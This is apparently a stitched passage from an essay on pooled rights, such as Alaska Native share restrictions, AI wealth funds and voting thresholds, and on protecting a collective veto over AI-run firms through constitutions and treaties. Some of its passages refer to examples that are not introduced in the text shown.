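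Native corporations in Alaska can also put assets into *settlement trusts*, and three regional corporations have set them up to pay benefits to their elders. *ANCSA at 35* (2007) compares the amendments that authorised these trusts to the 1934 law that stopped the division of tribal land, but notes that the amendments keep assets in Native ownership without making the federal government the trustee. Bryan (1988), a White House lawyer, suggested in *Enrolled Bill H.R. 278* warning that managers of a failing corporation could use a trust to escape the consequences of their own decisions. Under the U.S. Code, a corporation can set up a trust with a majority of the votes represented at a meeting, but it needs a majority of all votes to move substantially all its assets into one.

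Several recent proposals would give people a stake in the wealth that AI creates, but they differ in whether people could sell that stake. In a 2025 interview, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested giving everyone an equal allowance of AI output, measured in *tokens*, the small units of text that a language model processes. People could use their tokens, sell them or combine them for a shared project. Selling one year's allowance would do little lasting harm, since another would arrive the next year. Selling every future allowance for a lump sum would be the danger, and a ban on advance sales would prevent it.

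Other proposals resemble the Alaskan fund. In October 2025, Anthropic listed national wealth funds with stakes in AI among the policies governments might consider if AI disrupted the economy quickly. In 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth and could pay its returns directly to them. If a fund owns the assets and citizens receive only the returns, citizens have no shares for a buyer to accumulate, but the government could cut their payments.

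The investment accounts that the US Congress created for children in 2025 fall in between. The government puts in $1,000 for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, and the money goes into funds that track American companies. Families generally can't withdraw it before the child turns 18, but after that the child can. The restrictions on Alaska Native shares were also set to expire at first, but the shareholders got Congress to remove the expiry date.

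Russia's voucher program shows the risk of letting people sell shares in public wealth from the start. From 1992, the government gave citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people who needed cash sold theirs cheaply, and others entrusted them to investment funds that later collapsed. High inflation and dishonest managers also contributed to people's losses, so a ban on selling might have left them holding worthless shares. It would at least have prevented outsiders from buying up the vouchers of people who couldn't afford to wait.

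### Members who lose the vote

The White House lawyers objected to the Alaskan amendments on behalf of shareholders who wanted to sell. Bryan called the rules "paternalistic" and argued that Congress had promised these people a right to sell in 1991. She thought the courts might regard the extended ban as a taking of property that the government had to pay for. Officials also suspected that the boards of Native groups supported the bill more than their members did. The suspicion is reasonable, since directors gain when shareholders can't sell to someone who might replace them. But the memo contains no evidence for it, and the later votes to admit younger shareholders count somewhat against it.

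The charge of paternalism is weaker. The U.S. Congress found that shareholders themselves needed the power to decide when the restrictions should end, and the amendments gave it to them. A shareholder who wanted to sell was mostly opposed by other shareholders rather than by a government that thought it knew her interests better. Still, she was bound by a pool she might never have agreed to join.

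A pool can let a member who loses a vote leave. When a Native corporation votes to keep the ban, a shareholder who voted to end it may demand payment for her shares, but under the U.S. Code she can do so only if the shareholders also approved this at the same time. The condition protects the corporation from having to buy out many people at once, but it also means that those who lost the vote need the majority's approval to be bought out.

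Barring members from selling their shares can hurt them if the pool is badly run. Blair mentions a thirteenth regional corporation, for Alaska Natives who lived outside the state. It received money but no land, and the state dissolved it in 2013. Unlike shareholders in an ordinary company, its shareholders could not have sold if they saw trouble coming.

The problem is worse for holders of the veto if the majority votes to sell. Someone who wanted to keep the veto can't keep a private one, so she loses $10,000 of protection in return for whatever price the others accepted. American unions can impose a similar loss. In *14 Penn Plaza LLC v. Pyett* (2009), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that a union could agree to send its members' age discrimination claims to arbitration. A worker can therefore lose the right to take such a claim to court because of an agreement she voted against.

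The Court in *J.I. Case* had little sympathy for workers who could get a better deal alone. It said they were free to vote against the union, but "the majority rules". It added that private advantages create a suspicion that they come at the group's long-term expense. This is a fair answer to someone who wants extra pay, but much less satisfying for someone about to lose a protection. A pool should probably require more than a simple majority to give up a protection permanently.

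Requiring everyone's consent would go too far. If an offer is so good that each of the million holders has a 99.999% chance of accepting it, the chance that all of them accept is still only about 1 in 22,000. Some who refuse may just want more money, since any one holder could threaten to block a deal worth billions to the rest. A two-thirds rule removes this threat, and it would have blocked the $5,000 offer that passed by 600,000 votes to 400,000. But even a two-thirds rule may not protect a minority of holders who stand to lose far more than the rest.

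### One decision to influence

When holders sign separately, the firm doesn't need to mislead them. The bus driver's share almost certainly won't matter, so he has a good reason to take the money. In a joint vote, the truth gives holders a good reason to refuse, so the firm might try to change what they believe. If it could convince most of them that losing the veto would cost them $500 each instead of $10,000, they would accept $600 each. Even after spending $1 billion on the campaign, the firm would have ended the veto for $1.6 billion.

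Pooling thus avoids a problem that arises even when consent is sound, but increases the risk of unsound consent. It may still be an improvement, because laws against deception at least address that risk. Public debate also works better when everyone is considering the same offer. A journalist who exposes a misleading claim in a public campaign helps every voter, whereas a million private conversations might each contain a different misleading claim. AI assistants could help too, since an assistant that correctly told each holder her own signature would make no difference could also correctly tell her that the joint offer was bad.

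Repeated votes make persuasion more dangerous, because holders can refuse many times but can't take the veto back once they give it up. If each vote has an independent 5% chance of wrongly giving up the veto, the chance of losing it grows with every vote.

| How often the firm can force a vote | Votes in 20 years | Chance the veto survives |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 20 | 36% |
| Every two years | 10 | 60% |
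| Every five years | 4 | 81% |

The waiting periods in Alaska reduce this risk. Another remedy is to require two votes at least a year apart before a sale takes effect, so that a temporary scare or a clever campaign isn't enough to bring one about.

### What could serve as a pool for humanity

The people of a country already pool some of their protections through its constitution. A million citizens can't abolish the courts by each signing a letter. They have to amend the constitution, which often requires a large majority in the legislature, a referendum or both. If a country wrote the veto over AI-run firms into its constitution as a right of the people, the bus driver would have a vote on the veto's future but would not own a share of it that he or she could sell.

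Constitutions work within countries, but AI-run firms could operate across many. Suppose ten countries each have 100,000 of the million holders, and the veto lapses once six governments consent. A government that represents its people perfectly would count their loss as $1 billion. The firm could promise each government slightly more than that, payable only if the veto would have survived without its consent. All ten might then consent, and none would be paid, because the other nine consents would have been enough. Pooling people into countries only reduces the number of parties from a million to ten, and the developer in Dal Bó's example needed only three neighbours for this kind of offer to work. Governments would need a treaty that let them accept an offer only together and on the same terms.

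The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) gives all rights in deep seabed minerals to "mankind as a whole", with an international authority acting on its behalf. No state may claim these minerals, and nobody may sell them except under the treaty's rules. This precedent shows that humanity can legally own something jointly through a trustee, even without a register of members.

The seabed regime also has most of the weaknesses of other pools. The authority is supposed to protect the seabed and to raise revenue from mining it, so it has something to gain from approving mining. Its members are states, and no one has asked the world's people what they would accept. The United States never joined, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law, without going through the authority.

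How much damage an outsider can do depends on what the pool protects. A country that mines the seabed on its own takes minerals that belonged to everyone, whereas one that let its people sign away their protections against AI-run firms would at first mainly expose those people, while a veto remained in force in the other countries. The harm would spread if firms moved there and the remaining countries weakened their own rules to keep them. A pool could therefore start with a group of willing countries, provided they made access to their markets depend on respecting it.
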